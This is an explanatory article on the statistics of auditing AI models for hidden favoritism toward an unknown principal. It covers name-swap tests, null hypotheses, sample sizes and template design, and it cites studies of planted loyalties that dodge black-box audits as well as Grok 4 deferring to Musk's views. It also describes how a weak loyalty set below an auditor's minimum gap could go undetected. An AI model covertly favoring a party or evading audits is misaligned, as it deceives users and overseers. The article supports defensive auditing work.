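# Testing an AI model for favoritism when the favored party is unknown: sample sizes, false discoveries and adaptive designs

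## The search for an unknown favored party

An artificial intelligence model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it favor a particular party without telling the model's operators, auditors or users. That party, called the principal, may be a ruler, a political party, an executive, a company, a government agency or a state. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, help people screen job applicants, summarize news, write software and draft policy. A slight bias across all that work would be valuable to the principal and hard for any single user to notice. An auditor who suspects such a bias usually does not know whom it favors, and therefore has to test many names and decide which differences are real. The statistical problem is to do this with a limited number of queries and without accusing innocent people.

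The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, treats secret loyalties as a distinct problem because they have a specific beneficiary, which a defender can search for. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, harmful tendencies arise unintentionally in training and can take almost any form. The paper's research agenda has five parts: building models with known loyalties, testing existing detection methods on them, determining which ways of planting a loyalty are practical, protecting safety monitors and other infrastructure from tampering, and detecting and removing a loyalty after training.

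Loyalties vary in how widely they activate. One model might behave normally until a password appears, while another looks for a chance to serve its principal in every conversation. Loyalties also vary in the range of actions they cause, from a single fixed act, such as inserting a particular flaw into a program, to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical model loyal to the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. It is helpful on 99% of queries and leans toward Pyongyang's view only on the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. Those topics are the loyalty's activation condition, and an auditor who never raises them will see no sign of it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to one politician in small models. Auditors who did not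 know the politician's identity could hardly tell those models from ordinary ones.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is the best-known case of a deployed model deferring to one person, though the evidence suggests that the loyalty was not planted. Within days of the release, users noticed that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about the conflict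 concerned Musk's views. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behavior on a different question, whether humans should colonize Mars.

The copy of Grok 4's system prompt (xAI's standing instructions to the model) that Willison obtained did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model had reasoned from knowing that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and he saw "a good chance" that nobody had intended the behavior. xAI soon gave much the same account, saying that when asked what it thinks, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) quoted an interim version of the prompt in which xAI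 also promised to fix the underlying model.

Experimental results support the idea that information about its own identity can make a model partial, even when nobody has planted a bias in it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o attached either "GPT" or "Gemini", the name of Google's rival model, to lists of good and bad words. When GPT-4o was accessed through OpenAI's programming interface, with no cue about which model it was, its choices favored GPT 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. A line in the system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%, and a line falsely identifying it as Gemini lowered it to 0.2%.

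Grok 4's answers did depend on a principal, but no one has shown that this was deliberate, and the searches were visible in its reasoning. Grok later praised Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein, and Musk blamed adversarial prompting, meaning questions designed to provoke such answers (Engadget, *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*). Transcripts of the praise can't show whether he was right. Testing his explanation would require sending the same prompts with another executive's name in place of Musk's and checking whether the praise was just as lavish.

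### Changing only the name

That comparison is a name-swap test. The auditor writes a template, which is one prompt wording with a blank for the name, and fills the blank with one candidate after another. A candidate is any named entity that the auditor tests as a possible principal. An invented template might read:

> ____ has offered our museum a donation. One trustee objects, citing a newspaper column that accused the donor of trying to buy influence. Should we accept? Answer yes or no.

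The blank can hold the name of a president, a party, a software company or a ministry, and every "yes" counts as a favorable decision. If one donor gets a yes far more often than the others, the name must have caused the difference, since nothing else in the prompt changed.

The method is older than language models. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent employers fictitious résumés under names typical of white or Black Americans. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) reuses some of those names to audit document search software. Comparisons multiply quickly in such an audit. This one crossed 120 pairs of names and 14 templates with the rest of its design, which produced 55,440 tests.

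In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran a name-swap test on current commercial models. In their prompt, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. The prompt stays the same except for the company's name, which is one of six. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which would encourage the user to invest. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

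A single answer cannot show any of this. A language model generates a response one word or word fragment at a time, drawing each according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Willison noted that another user asked Grok 4 the same one-word question and got "Palestine", after Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's. Small changes of wording matter too. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok produced a long comparison table. An auditor therefore needs several templates, and also repeats, which are further responses sampled from the same template with the same name. From these the auditor computes each candidate's favorable rate, then subtracts the rate for comparison candidates to get the gap. Betley and colleagues, who sampled many responses per prompt, point out that this method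 measures bias across the whole set of responses and cannot show whether any particular response was biased.

### How long the list is

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials of a few governments and the leaders of AI companies. Including every technical insider with access to training systems adds perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority names. The essay calls both numbers "tractably small".

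That count is based largely on who could plant a loyalty, but the model may be loyal to someone other than the person who planted it. *AI Integrity* (2026), which profiles possible attackers, lists recruiting insiders among the methods open to a state, and foreign recruitment among an insider's motives. In such a case, the engineer who tampered with the training data would be on the list of insiders, but the model would favor someone else. A cautious auditor therefore adds political parties, ministries, intelligence agencies and firms that stand to gain, which brings the list to a few thousand names. The auditor can afford to query the model about all of them, but with so many names, chance alone can make some appear favored.

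### Luck and favoritism

Suppose that ordinary donors get a yes half the time, and one candidate gets 60 yeses in 100 queries. The null hypothesis is that this candidate is not favored, so its true rate is also 50%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this high if the null hypothesis is true, which here is 2.8%. Researchers customarily treat a p-value below 5% as significant, so an auditor who follows this custom will flag the candidate. The probability that the candidate is not favored is a different number, because it also depends on how many unfavored candidates the auditor has tested. With a long list, the two numbers differ greatly.

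Flagging an innocent candidate is a false positive, and a test at the 5% level does this for about one in every 20 innocent candidates. Missing a favored candidate is a false negative. The rate of false negatives depends on the effect size, which here is the gap, and on the number of queries. Power is the probability that the test flags a candidate favored by a stated amount. If the true rate is 60%, a gap of ten percentage points, 100 queries give a power of a little over 60%, so the test would miss the favored candidate more than one time in three.

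All of these quantities appear in *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), which asked 21 models from seven AI companies about 206 unflattering news stories, using 25 templates, and had other models score how favorable each response was. For each company, the null hypothesis was that its models respond no more favorably to its own bad press than other models do, or than they respond to other companies' bad press. To get p-values, Finke and Casper adjusted the scores for differences between models, stories, judges and templates, then shuffled what remained a million times to see what differences chance alone would produce. The real differences for xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic were at the extreme edge of the shuffled differences, and OpenAI's p-value was two in a million.

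The effect sizes were much less alike. On a scale where 1 would mean complete partiality, xAI's models scored 0.148 and OpenAI's 0.036. A tiny p-value means that luck is a poor explanation for a difference, even a small one. The study found no evidence of partiality in Alibaba's, Meta's or Google's models, but this does not prove that they are neutral. The 95% confidence interval for Alibaba, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran up to 0.022. Finke and Casper could not determine from the data why the other four companies' models favor their makers, but they consider a deliberate choice, a side effect of training and a goal that the models developed on their own.

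### One principal among 2,400

Finke and Casper needed only seven hypotheses because they knew in advance whom each model might favor. An auditor without a suspect has a much harder task. In an invented example, there are 2,400 candidates, and each query ends in a favorable or an unfavorable decision. The auditor knows that ordinary candidates have a favorable rate of 50%. One candidate, the principal, has a rate of 60%, and the other 2,399 are ordinary.

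If the auditor tests every candidate at the usual 5% level, the test will flag about 120 innocent candidates on average (2,399 × 0.05). With exactly 100 queries per candidate, the number is closer to 106, because the cutoff must be a whole number of yeses, which makes the test slightly stricter than 5%. Even if the test also flags the principal, it will be one of more than a hundred flagged candidates, about 99% of them innocent.

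After 240,000 queries, accusing the candidate with the highest score would still be wrong more than nine times in ten. The principal can expect about 60 favorable decisions in 100, but about 68 innocent candidates will get 60 or more by chance.

The auditor has to decide how much data to collect on each candidate to distinguish a ten-point gap from chance. The auditor also has to set an error rate for the whole list, since a 5% rate per name would produce a hundred-odd false accusations. Nearly all of those 240,000 queries went to candidates the model didn't favor, many of whom looked ordinary early on, so the auditor needs a rule for choosing which candidate to query next. These choices affect one another. A stricter standard of proof requires more queries per candidate, and a good rule for allocating queries can offset some of that increase.

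## What counts as favoritism when no two names are treated alike

In the invented example of 2,400 candidates, every ordinary candidate has a favorable rate of exactly 50%. Real models' responses are less even because the models learn from text that praises some people, condemns some companies and hardly mentions most names. An auditor therefore has to define "not favored" before testing for it. It could mean that the candidate's rate equals everyone else's, or that the gap between them is below a stated minimum. It could also mean that the gap is no larger than harmless changes of wording produce, or no larger than in a model the auditor trusts. Each definition is a different null hypothesis, so the choice affects which candidates the audit reports as favored.

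### Why equality fails

Suppose a candidate's true rate is 51% because its name appears in slightly more good news than most. With 100 queries, a test of whether the rate is above 50% flags this candidate about 7% of the time, barely more often than it flags a candidate at exactly 50%. With 10,000 queries it flags the candidate 64% of the time, and with 100,000 it practically always does. These flags are correct, since the true rate is above 50%. But almost every real name differs slightly from the average, so with enough queries an auditor would reject exact equality for almost every name on the list. Even if the auditor tested only for rates above the average, the test would flag roughly half the names.

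Even two ways of writing the same name can produce different answers. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, whether the statistician R.A. Fisher was great, with and without the dots after his initials. Over 168,700 responses to each version, the model answered "yes" about 87.0% of the time without the dots and 94.8% with them, a difference far too large to be chance. The dots may not account for all of it, because the paper gives one of the questions in two forms, one of which also changes "great" to "a great man". Still, few users would think the two questions differed in meaning, and the gap of almost eight percentage points is close to the principal's ten-point gap in the example.

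### 2,412 names in sixteen models

Differences between names are just as easy to find. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies, about as many in total as the example has candidates. They put each name into about 4,000 sentence templates covering four tasks, such as judging a country's credibility or a company's financial risk. Sixteen openly available models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Cohere classified the sentences in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of the instructions. This produced 1.9 billion data points.

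Each sentence contains enough information to determine the right label. If a country's "funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification", the right label is "not credible", whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. Any effect of the name is therefore the kind of bias that interests Elbouanani and colleagues.

To measure it, they gave each label a weight, with higher weights for more favorable labels. The raw score *s* is the average weight under the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels. If "credible" has weight 2, "not credible" has weight 1, and the model gives "credible" a probability of 30%, then *s* is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. The next step compares this with the scores of all names of the same kind in the same sentence:

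δ = (*s* − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean score of those names and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Averaging δ over the templates in a task, and then over the four tasks, gives the name's bias score. A score of zero means that the models treat the name like the average name, and a positive score means that they treat it more favorably. These were the extremes, averaged over all models, languages and instructions:

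| Most favored politicians | Least favored politicians | Most favored countries | Least favored countries and territories | Most favored companies | Least favored companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacinda Ardern, +0.55 | Donald Trump, −0.87 | Sweden, +0.62 | North Korea, −1.26 | Google, +0.82 | PDVSA, −0.59 |
| Alexei Navalny, +0.50 | Silvio Berlusconi, −0.63 | Denmark, +0.60 | Gaza Strip, −1.01 | Microsoft, +0.69 | Zimbabwe Defence Industries, −0.54 |
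| Joe Biden, +0.37 | Marine Le Pen, −0.52 | Norway, +0.58 | Syria, −0.91 | Coca-Cola, +0.64 | National Railways of Zimbabwe, −0.38 |
| Caroline Lucas, +0.32 | Vladimir Zhirinovsky, −0.45 | Switzerland, +0.58 | Russia, −0.54 | LVMH, +0.64 | Military Industry Corporation, −0.34 |
| Jeremy Corbyn, +0.31 | Viktor Yanukovych, −0.45 | Finland, +0.56 | Venezuela, −0.53 | Toyota, +0.57 | TEPCO, −0.28 |

The scores are relative because the formula divides by σ, so a name can score well above zero even in a sentence where all the names receive nearly the same probabilities. Google's +0.82 therefore can't be converted into a gap in percentage points. A name's score can also change sign between tasks. Israel averaged +0.149 on three of the tasks and −0.427 on the one about breaches of international law.

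A test of exact equality would be useless on these data. Each politician has nearly 800,000 scores. If an analyst treated the scores as independent, the standard error of a politician's average (its typical error from chance) would be about 0.001. A politician with a true score of just 0.01 would then be about nine standard errors from the average, and the analyst would declare a bias. Elbouanani and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging each name's scores before testing. Each politician then counts once, and a comparison between groups of politicians uses at most 984 observations instead of 784 million.

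Tested this way, politicians from the center to the left scored an average of 0.040, compared with −0.052 for those on the right and far right. Women scored higher than men, and Western industrialized countries scored higher than the Global South. This is good evidence that the models treat the groups differently on average, but the comparisons do not test individual names. The political groups differ by only 0.09, so Ardern's politics explain little of her +0.55. Group averages could also hide a loyalty. In the invented example, one principal with a ten-point gap raises the average of all 2,400 candidates by only 0.004 points. The table also averages over sixteen models, so a loyalty planted in one of them would appear at a sixteenth of its strength.

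Models do not treat obscure names equally either. When Elbouanani and colleagues looked for politicians with similar patterns of scores, the closest pairs, such as Piotr Zgorzelski and Piotr Grzymowicz, mostly shared a first name. The models apparently rely on associations with the first name when they have little information about the person.

An older study by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), covered more people, with assessments of 3,991 political figures, or 3,978 after the researchers removed unusable responses. They asked 19 models to describe each person in up to six languages. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, what the writer probably thought of the person. American models prompted in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition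 politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

For that comparison, Buyl and colleagues ran a separate significance test on each person. At the 5% level, 3,978 tests would produce about 200 false positives even if the two sets of models did not differ, and they describe no correction for this. They showed only the 20 largest differences in each direction, and they treated the significance values as relative because some models and languages give more positive ratings overall. The political pattern among the 40 names is too consistent to be luck, but that does not make the result for any one name reliable.

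### Setting a minimum gap

Biologists ran into the same problem when they began comparing the activity of thousands of genes. Genes influence one another, so a treatment that affects some of them will probably affect many others slightly. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* argues that a difference of exactly zero is therefore implausible for many genes, if not most. A large enough experiment will detect differences that are too small to matter. *From reads to genes to pathways* reports an analysis that found more than 5,000 genes whose activity differed between pregnant and lactating mice. To shorten the list, the analysts tested whether each gene's activity had changed by more than a factor of 1.5.

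An auditor can do the same with names by testing the null hypothesis that the candidate's gap is at most, say, five percentage points. This null hypothesis is composite, meaning that it covers a range of values instead of one. To get a p-value, the auditor assumes the value in that range that is hardest to reject, as *Statistical analysis of differential gene expression relative to a fold change threshold* explains for genes. Here that is a gap of exactly five points, because data that are implausible under that gap are even more implausible under any smaller one.

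*edgeR v4* warns that testing candidates against zero and then filtering them by the size of their measured gap can let through too many false discoveries. Suppose the filter discards candidates whose measured gap is below five points. A candidate with a true gap of four points and 2,500 queries, enough to make the typical error of the measured gap about one point, will almost certainly give a significant result against zero. Its measured gap will exceed five points by luck about 16% of the time, so this method will flag it about that often. A direct test of the five-point null hypothesis requires a measured gap of more than about 6.6 points and flags the candidate only 0.4% of the time.

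This protection requires about four times as many queries for a principal with a ten-point gap, because that gap is only five points above the minimum and detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many. The auditor also has to justify the five-point minimum, and could base it on the harm that a gap of that size would do or on the measured spread of gaps among ordinary names.

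### Allowing for harmless rewording

Acharyya and colleagues use the model's own inconsistency as the standard. Their null hypothesis is that the rate of "yes" for a new question lies within the range of rates produced by harmless rewordings of the original question. The user decides which rewordings are harmless. For the question about Fisher, Acharyya and colleagues included several ways of writing his name, with and without the title "Professor", and "biostatistician" in place of "statistician".

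The test draws *m* of these rewordings at random and samples *r* responses to each. This gives estimated rates *p*₁ to *p*ₘ. The analyst also samples *r* responses to the new question, estimates its rate *p′*, and finds the rewording whose rate is closest:

*T* = the smallest of |*p*₁ − *p′*|, |*p*₂ − *p′*|, …, |*p*ₘ − *p′*|

The test rejects the null hypothesis if *T* is above a chosen threshold, so a new question counts as different only if its rate is far from that of every rewording in the sample. In the experiment, the test seldom rejected the null hypothesis for the version with dots in the initials. It readily detected the change when the question called Fisher a "eugenicist" instead of a statistician and, with a large enough budget, when it called him a "geneticist".

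The test cannot detect a difference if the new question's true rate lies inside the range, no matter how much data we collect. Adding rewordings while keeping *r* fixed also reduces the test's power, because one of the estimated rates is more likely to land near *p′* by chance. But using only a few rewordings may leave parts of the range uncovered and cause false positives. Acharyya and colleagues show that *r* has to grow faster than the square of *m* for the test to become reliable.

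For a single comparison in their example, the formulas did not guarantee a false positive rate below 10% until the budget reached two million responses. Simulations showed that the true error rates can be well below the guaranteed ones. Generating more than 20 million one-word answers took about 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $200. But this was a small model running on rented hardware, and an auditor who pays for each call to a large commercial model would pay much more.

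In a name-swap audit, rewording the questions shows how inconsistent a model is, not how much its treatment of ordinary names varies. A model might favor Sweden by ten points in every wording of a question. That gap would exceed any difference that rewording produces, so the test would flag Sweden even though nobody had planted a loyalty to it.

### Comparison with a trusted model

Elbouanani and colleagues found similar biases in models from four companies, which suggests that the cause is text all of them were trained on. A secret loyalty, by contrast, might exist in only one model. The fourth null hypothesis is therefore that the candidate's gap in the suspect model exceeds its gap in a trusted reference model by at most a small tolerance.

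Finke and Casper used other companies' models as the reference. A damaging story would lower the scores from every company's models, so the severity of a scandal did not distort their results.

The same approach can separate loyalty from fame. In their experiments on self-preference, Lehr and colleagues found that models generally associated Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with the most positive words, followed by OpenAI's Sam Altman and then Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who is less widely known. But telling a model which company had made it shifted its associations toward that company's chief executive. The ranking alone would have suggested a preference for Pichai. The favoritism became visible when each name was compared with itself under different model identities.

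Lamerton and Roger define a loyalty as an increase over the baseline model in the probability of responses that favor the principal. Some of their untampered baselines also gave loyal-looking responses in audits that named the principal and described the activation condition.

The auditor should not require the two models to behave identically. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for customers who want to know whether a provider is running the model it advertises. Its null hypothesis is that the two models behave identically, so it can detect any change, including further training or compression to save memory. This suits the customer, but an auditor looking for favoritism would get a positive result from almost any routine update.

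A comparison is more useful if it identifies what has changed. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), one language model reads paired responses from two others and proposes a description of how they differ. A blinded test then checks the description against responses not used to produce it, with a correction for the number of descriptions tested. An auditor could use such a method to find topics or names worth adding to a name-swap test.

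The main difficulty is finding a reference model to trust. An earlier version of the same model is the closest match, but it may already contain the loyalty. A model from another company is less likely to contain it, unless both companies trained on the same tampered data, but its ordinary preferences will differ, as Buyl and colleagues found when they compared American and Chinese models. Successive versions from one company also differ. In the audit of 2,412 names, Alibaba's newer models showed slightly larger biases on average than older ones of the same size. The null hypothesis therefore needs a tolerance for ordinary differences between models, and several reference models are safer than one.

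### Three candidates under four definitions

To compare the null hypotheses, suppose that the ordinary candidates in the example have different rates that average 50%. The candidates include a popular statesman and a company with a recent scandal, neither connected to the model. The principal, whose rate is still 60%, is now also famous. The auditor has enough data to measure all the rates almost exactly, and has a clean reference model whose average rate is also 50%. The minimum gap is five points, harmless rewording changes rates by up to eight points, and the tolerance for the reference model is five points. All these numbers are invented, though the eight points are close to the difference in the Fisher experiment.

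| Null hypothesis | Popular statesman: 57% in the suspect model, 57% in the reference | Company with a scandal: 43% in the suspect model, 43% in the reference | Famous principal: 60% in the suspect model, 54% in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate equals the average | Flagged | Flagged as different, though not favored | Flagged |
| Gap of at most 5 points | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Gap of at most 8 points, the range of harmless rewording | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
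| Gap at most 5 points larger than in the reference model | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |

Under the first two definitions, the statesman counts as favored because he is popular. Under the rewording standard he does not, but only because his seven-point gap is smaller than eight. A statesman's nine-point gap would count as favoritism, while a planted loyalty worth seven points to an otherwise average candidate would not. Only by comparison with the reference model can we tell that ordinary popularity accounts for all of the statesman's advantage but less than half of the principal's.

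The company with the scandal shows another weakness of the first three definitions. If it is the principal after all, and the loyalty raises its rate from 43% to 53%, its gap is now only three points. That is below the five-point minimum, and the rewording test doesn't flag it either. A test of equality does flag it, but along with about half the list. The comparison with the reference model shows the full ten-point increase. A principal with a bad reputation could well want such a loyalty, and without a reference model an auditor would probably miss it.

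When the favored party is unknown, the most defensible definition of favoritism is a minimum gap between how the tested model and one or more reference models treat the same name. If no reference model is available, the next best option is a minimum gap between that name and comparable names. The auditor should then expect to flag popular candidates and should not describe a flag as evidence of tampering.

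### Weak loyalties

A test that ignores gaps below a set minimum misses weak loyalties. Someone who knows or guesses that auditors use a minimum of five percentage points could plant a loyalty that favors the principal by four. Over a million decisions, that would still give the principal 40,000 extra favorable outcomes. The minimum is also arbitrary, so an auditor who wants a clean result could set it high.

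Returning to a test of exact equality would flag the four-point principal, but it would also flag every ordinary candidate that is slightly more popular than average, so the auditor still would not know which one was planted.

The arbitrariness of the minimum is easier to deal with. *Topconfects*, a program for ranking genes, avoids a single cutoff by finding the largest minimum effect that each gene's data support. In the audit, a candidate with 60% favorable decisions in 2,500 queries would pass any minimum up to about 8.4 points, while one with 60% in 100 queries would pass only up to about two points. Readers who consider a three-point loyalty dangerous can apply that minimum to the published list, and the auditor cannot hide a result by choosing a convenient minimum.

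The auditor can also report how large a loyalty the data rule out. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes equivalence testing, in which the null hypothesis is that a difference is large enough to matter, and the analyst tries to reject it. If a candidate's measured rate is exactly 50% after 100 queries, gaps of up to about eight points remain plausible, so the auditor can't rule out a five-point loyalty. With 2,500 queries the limit falls to about 1.6 points, and the auditor can rule out a loyalty of that size.

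That limit applies to the total gap, which would be misleading for the company with the scandal. To rule out a planted loyalty in that case, the auditor has to apply the same test to the difference between the suspect and reference models. If ordinary updates often change a candidate's gap by three points, the auditor can't distinguish a two-point loyalty from an ordinary change by running more queries, and would need other evidence, such as the training data.

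## How many queries one candidate needs

Suppose the auditor knows that ordinary candidates have a favorable rate of 50% and wants to detect a candidate whose rate is 60%. The number of queries needed depends on the size of that gap, the false positive rate the auditor will accept, and the power the auditor wants. How the auditor divides the queries among templates can matter as much as the total number.

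### The basic formula

Each favorable response counts as 1 and each unfavorable response as 0. If the true rate of favorable responses is *p*, the variance of one response is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.24 at 60%. Averaging *n* independent responses divides the variance by *n*, so the standard error of the measured rate is about √(0.25/*n*).

A one-sided test flags the candidate if the measured gap is more than *z*α standard errors above zero. For a 5% false positive rate, *z*α is 1.645, because a normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time. To catch a favored candidate with 80% probability, the true gap δ must lie another 0.842 standard errors above that cutoff. Calling this second number *z*β, we get

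δ = (*z*α + *z*β) × √(0.25/*n*)

and therefore

*n* = 0.25 × (*z*α + *z*β)² / δ²

Detecting a gap of ten percentage points takes about 155 queries (0.25 × 2.487² / 0.1²). Because the gap is squared, halving it quadruples the number of queries.

| True gap | Queries for 80% power | Queries for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 39 | 54 |
| 10 points | 155 | 215 |
| 5 points | 619 | 857 |
| 2 points | 3,865 | 5,353 |
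| 1 point | 15,457 | 21,410 |

Testing the 2,400 candidates at 155 queries each takes 372,000 queries. A real search would need more, because testing this many names requires a stricter standard than 5% per name.

The formula ignores the fact that the number of favorable responses must be a whole number. With 155 queries, an exact test must require at least 89 favorable responses, because an ordinary candidate gets 88 or more slightly over 5% of the time. The exact power is then about 77%. Adding a query can slightly lower the power if it raises the cutoff by one. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, therefore choose a sample size beyond which the power of an exact test never falls below the target. By their rule, the example needs about 170 queries.

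### Five templates with 31 repeats each

The formula assumes that the 155 responses are independent measurements of the candidate's overall rate, which isn't true if many of them come from the same template. An ordinary candidate might do well on a question about a museum donation and badly on one about a building permit. Repeating the museum question makes the estimate for that question more precise but doesn't show how the candidate does on the permit question.

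The measured gap therefore has two sources of error. One is the randomness of the model's responses to a given template. The other is the choice of templates, since the name matters more in some than in others. With *K* templates and *r* repeats of each,

variance of the mean gap = (between-template variance / *K*) + (within-template variance / *Kr*)

Repeats reduce only the second term. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands a model recommends, likewise distinguishes the randomness of sampling, which repeating a question averages out, from the effect of phrasing, which can be measured only by varying the prompt.

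Suppose each candidate's gap in the example varies between templates with a standard deviation of ten points, a variance of 0.01. The total variance of a single response is still 0.25, so 0.24 remains within templates. With five templates and 31 repeats of each, the standard error of the mean gap is √(0.01/5 + 0.24/155), or about 6.0 points. Treating all 155 responses as independent would give 4.0 points.

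This hurts the audit either way. If the auditor uses the correct standard error, the cutoff rises from 6.6 points to 9.8, and the power falls from 80% to about 51%. If the auditor uses the wrong one, the test flags about 13% of ordinary candidates instead of 5%. The same 155 queries do better when they cover more templates:

| Templates × repeats | Standard error of the gap | Power with the correct standard error | False positive rate if the analysis treats responses as independent |
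|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 155 | 10.7 points | 24% | 27% |
| 5 × 31 | 6.0 points | 51% | 13% |
| 31 × 5 | 4.3 points | 75% | 6% |
| 155 × 1 | 4.0 points | 80% | 5% |

The power figures assume that the auditor already knows how much gaps vary between templates. An auditor who has to estimate this from the same five templates needs a stricter cutoff, and the power drops to about 40%.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) made this problem familiar to people who test language models. Some reading tests ask many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, long used in the social sciences, which allow for correlation among results from the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the one calculated by treating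 the questions as independent. In the name-swap example, each template is a cluster, and the 155 responses contain about as much information as 70 independent ones.

If an analysis wrongly treats repeats of the same template as independent, adding more repeats makes it flag more ordinary candidates. With five templates and 1,000 repeats of each, such an analysis would flag about 40% of them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing had language models judge the same pairs of answers. When the analysis used one judge and one prompt wording, its 95% confidence intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons. This share was lower than at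 100 comparisons because the intervals had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

Whether the naive analysis is wrong depends on what the auditor wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model favors a candidate on average across these five templates can ignore the between-template variance. But an accusation of secret loyalty normally implies that the favoritism extends to prompts the auditor did not try.

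### When a new template beats another repeat

Fixing the number of queries also fixes *Kr*, so the second term of the variance does not change, but adding templates reduces the first term. If new templates take no effort to write, the best design therefore uses every template once.

With only five templates, no number of repeats raises the power above about 72% in the example. Seven templates can reach 80%, but only with about 180 repeats each, or nearly 1,300 queries per candidate. Twenty templates reach 80% with 11 repeats each, or 220 queries per candidate.

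Good templates do cost something, because someone has to write them and check that they make sense with every name. If a template costs as much per candidate as *c* queries, the most economical number of repeats is

*r* = √(*c* × within-template variance / between-template variance)

An audit of 2,400 candidates spreads the cost of each template over all of them, so a template that costs as much to prepare as 2,400 queries adds the cost of one query per candidate. In the example, *c* is then 1 and the best number of repeats is √24, or about five. An auditor testing a single candidate with the same template would have *c* = 2,400 and should repeat it about 240 times.

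An auditor who can write more templates gains more from a new template than from repeating an old one. Either reduces the error from random answers by the same amount, but a new template also reduces the error from the choice of templates. Averaging repeated answers can be very effective on an existing benchmark, where the number of questions is fixed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models on the same questions and found that the randomness of their answers usually contributed more error than the choice of questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two versions of a model in training differed so consistently across tasks that the error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from random answers.

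Repeating questions also stops helping sooner than one might expect. In Miller's worked example, which compares two models on 198 questions, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. If the extra answers had been independent, it would have fallen to about 4.2.

Templates should also differ in substance. Messing analyzed results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72.2% of the variance of the average score, while differences between wordings of the instructions accounted for 2.7%. Ten versions of the museum question would probably add less information than ten different decisions, although a small rewording can matter, as it did with the question about R.A. Fisher.

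The effect of a prompt also depends on what the auditor measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 responses per prompt. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Random variation between responses from the same model to the same prompt explained 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas.

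These percentages describe overall scores, not gaps between names, so none of them can replace the ten-point standard deviation in the example. Studies of names do suggest the between-template variance is large. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran of job, loan and medical cases that differed only by name. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Switching between rating and ranking the applicants had an effect comparable to that of the demographic differences.

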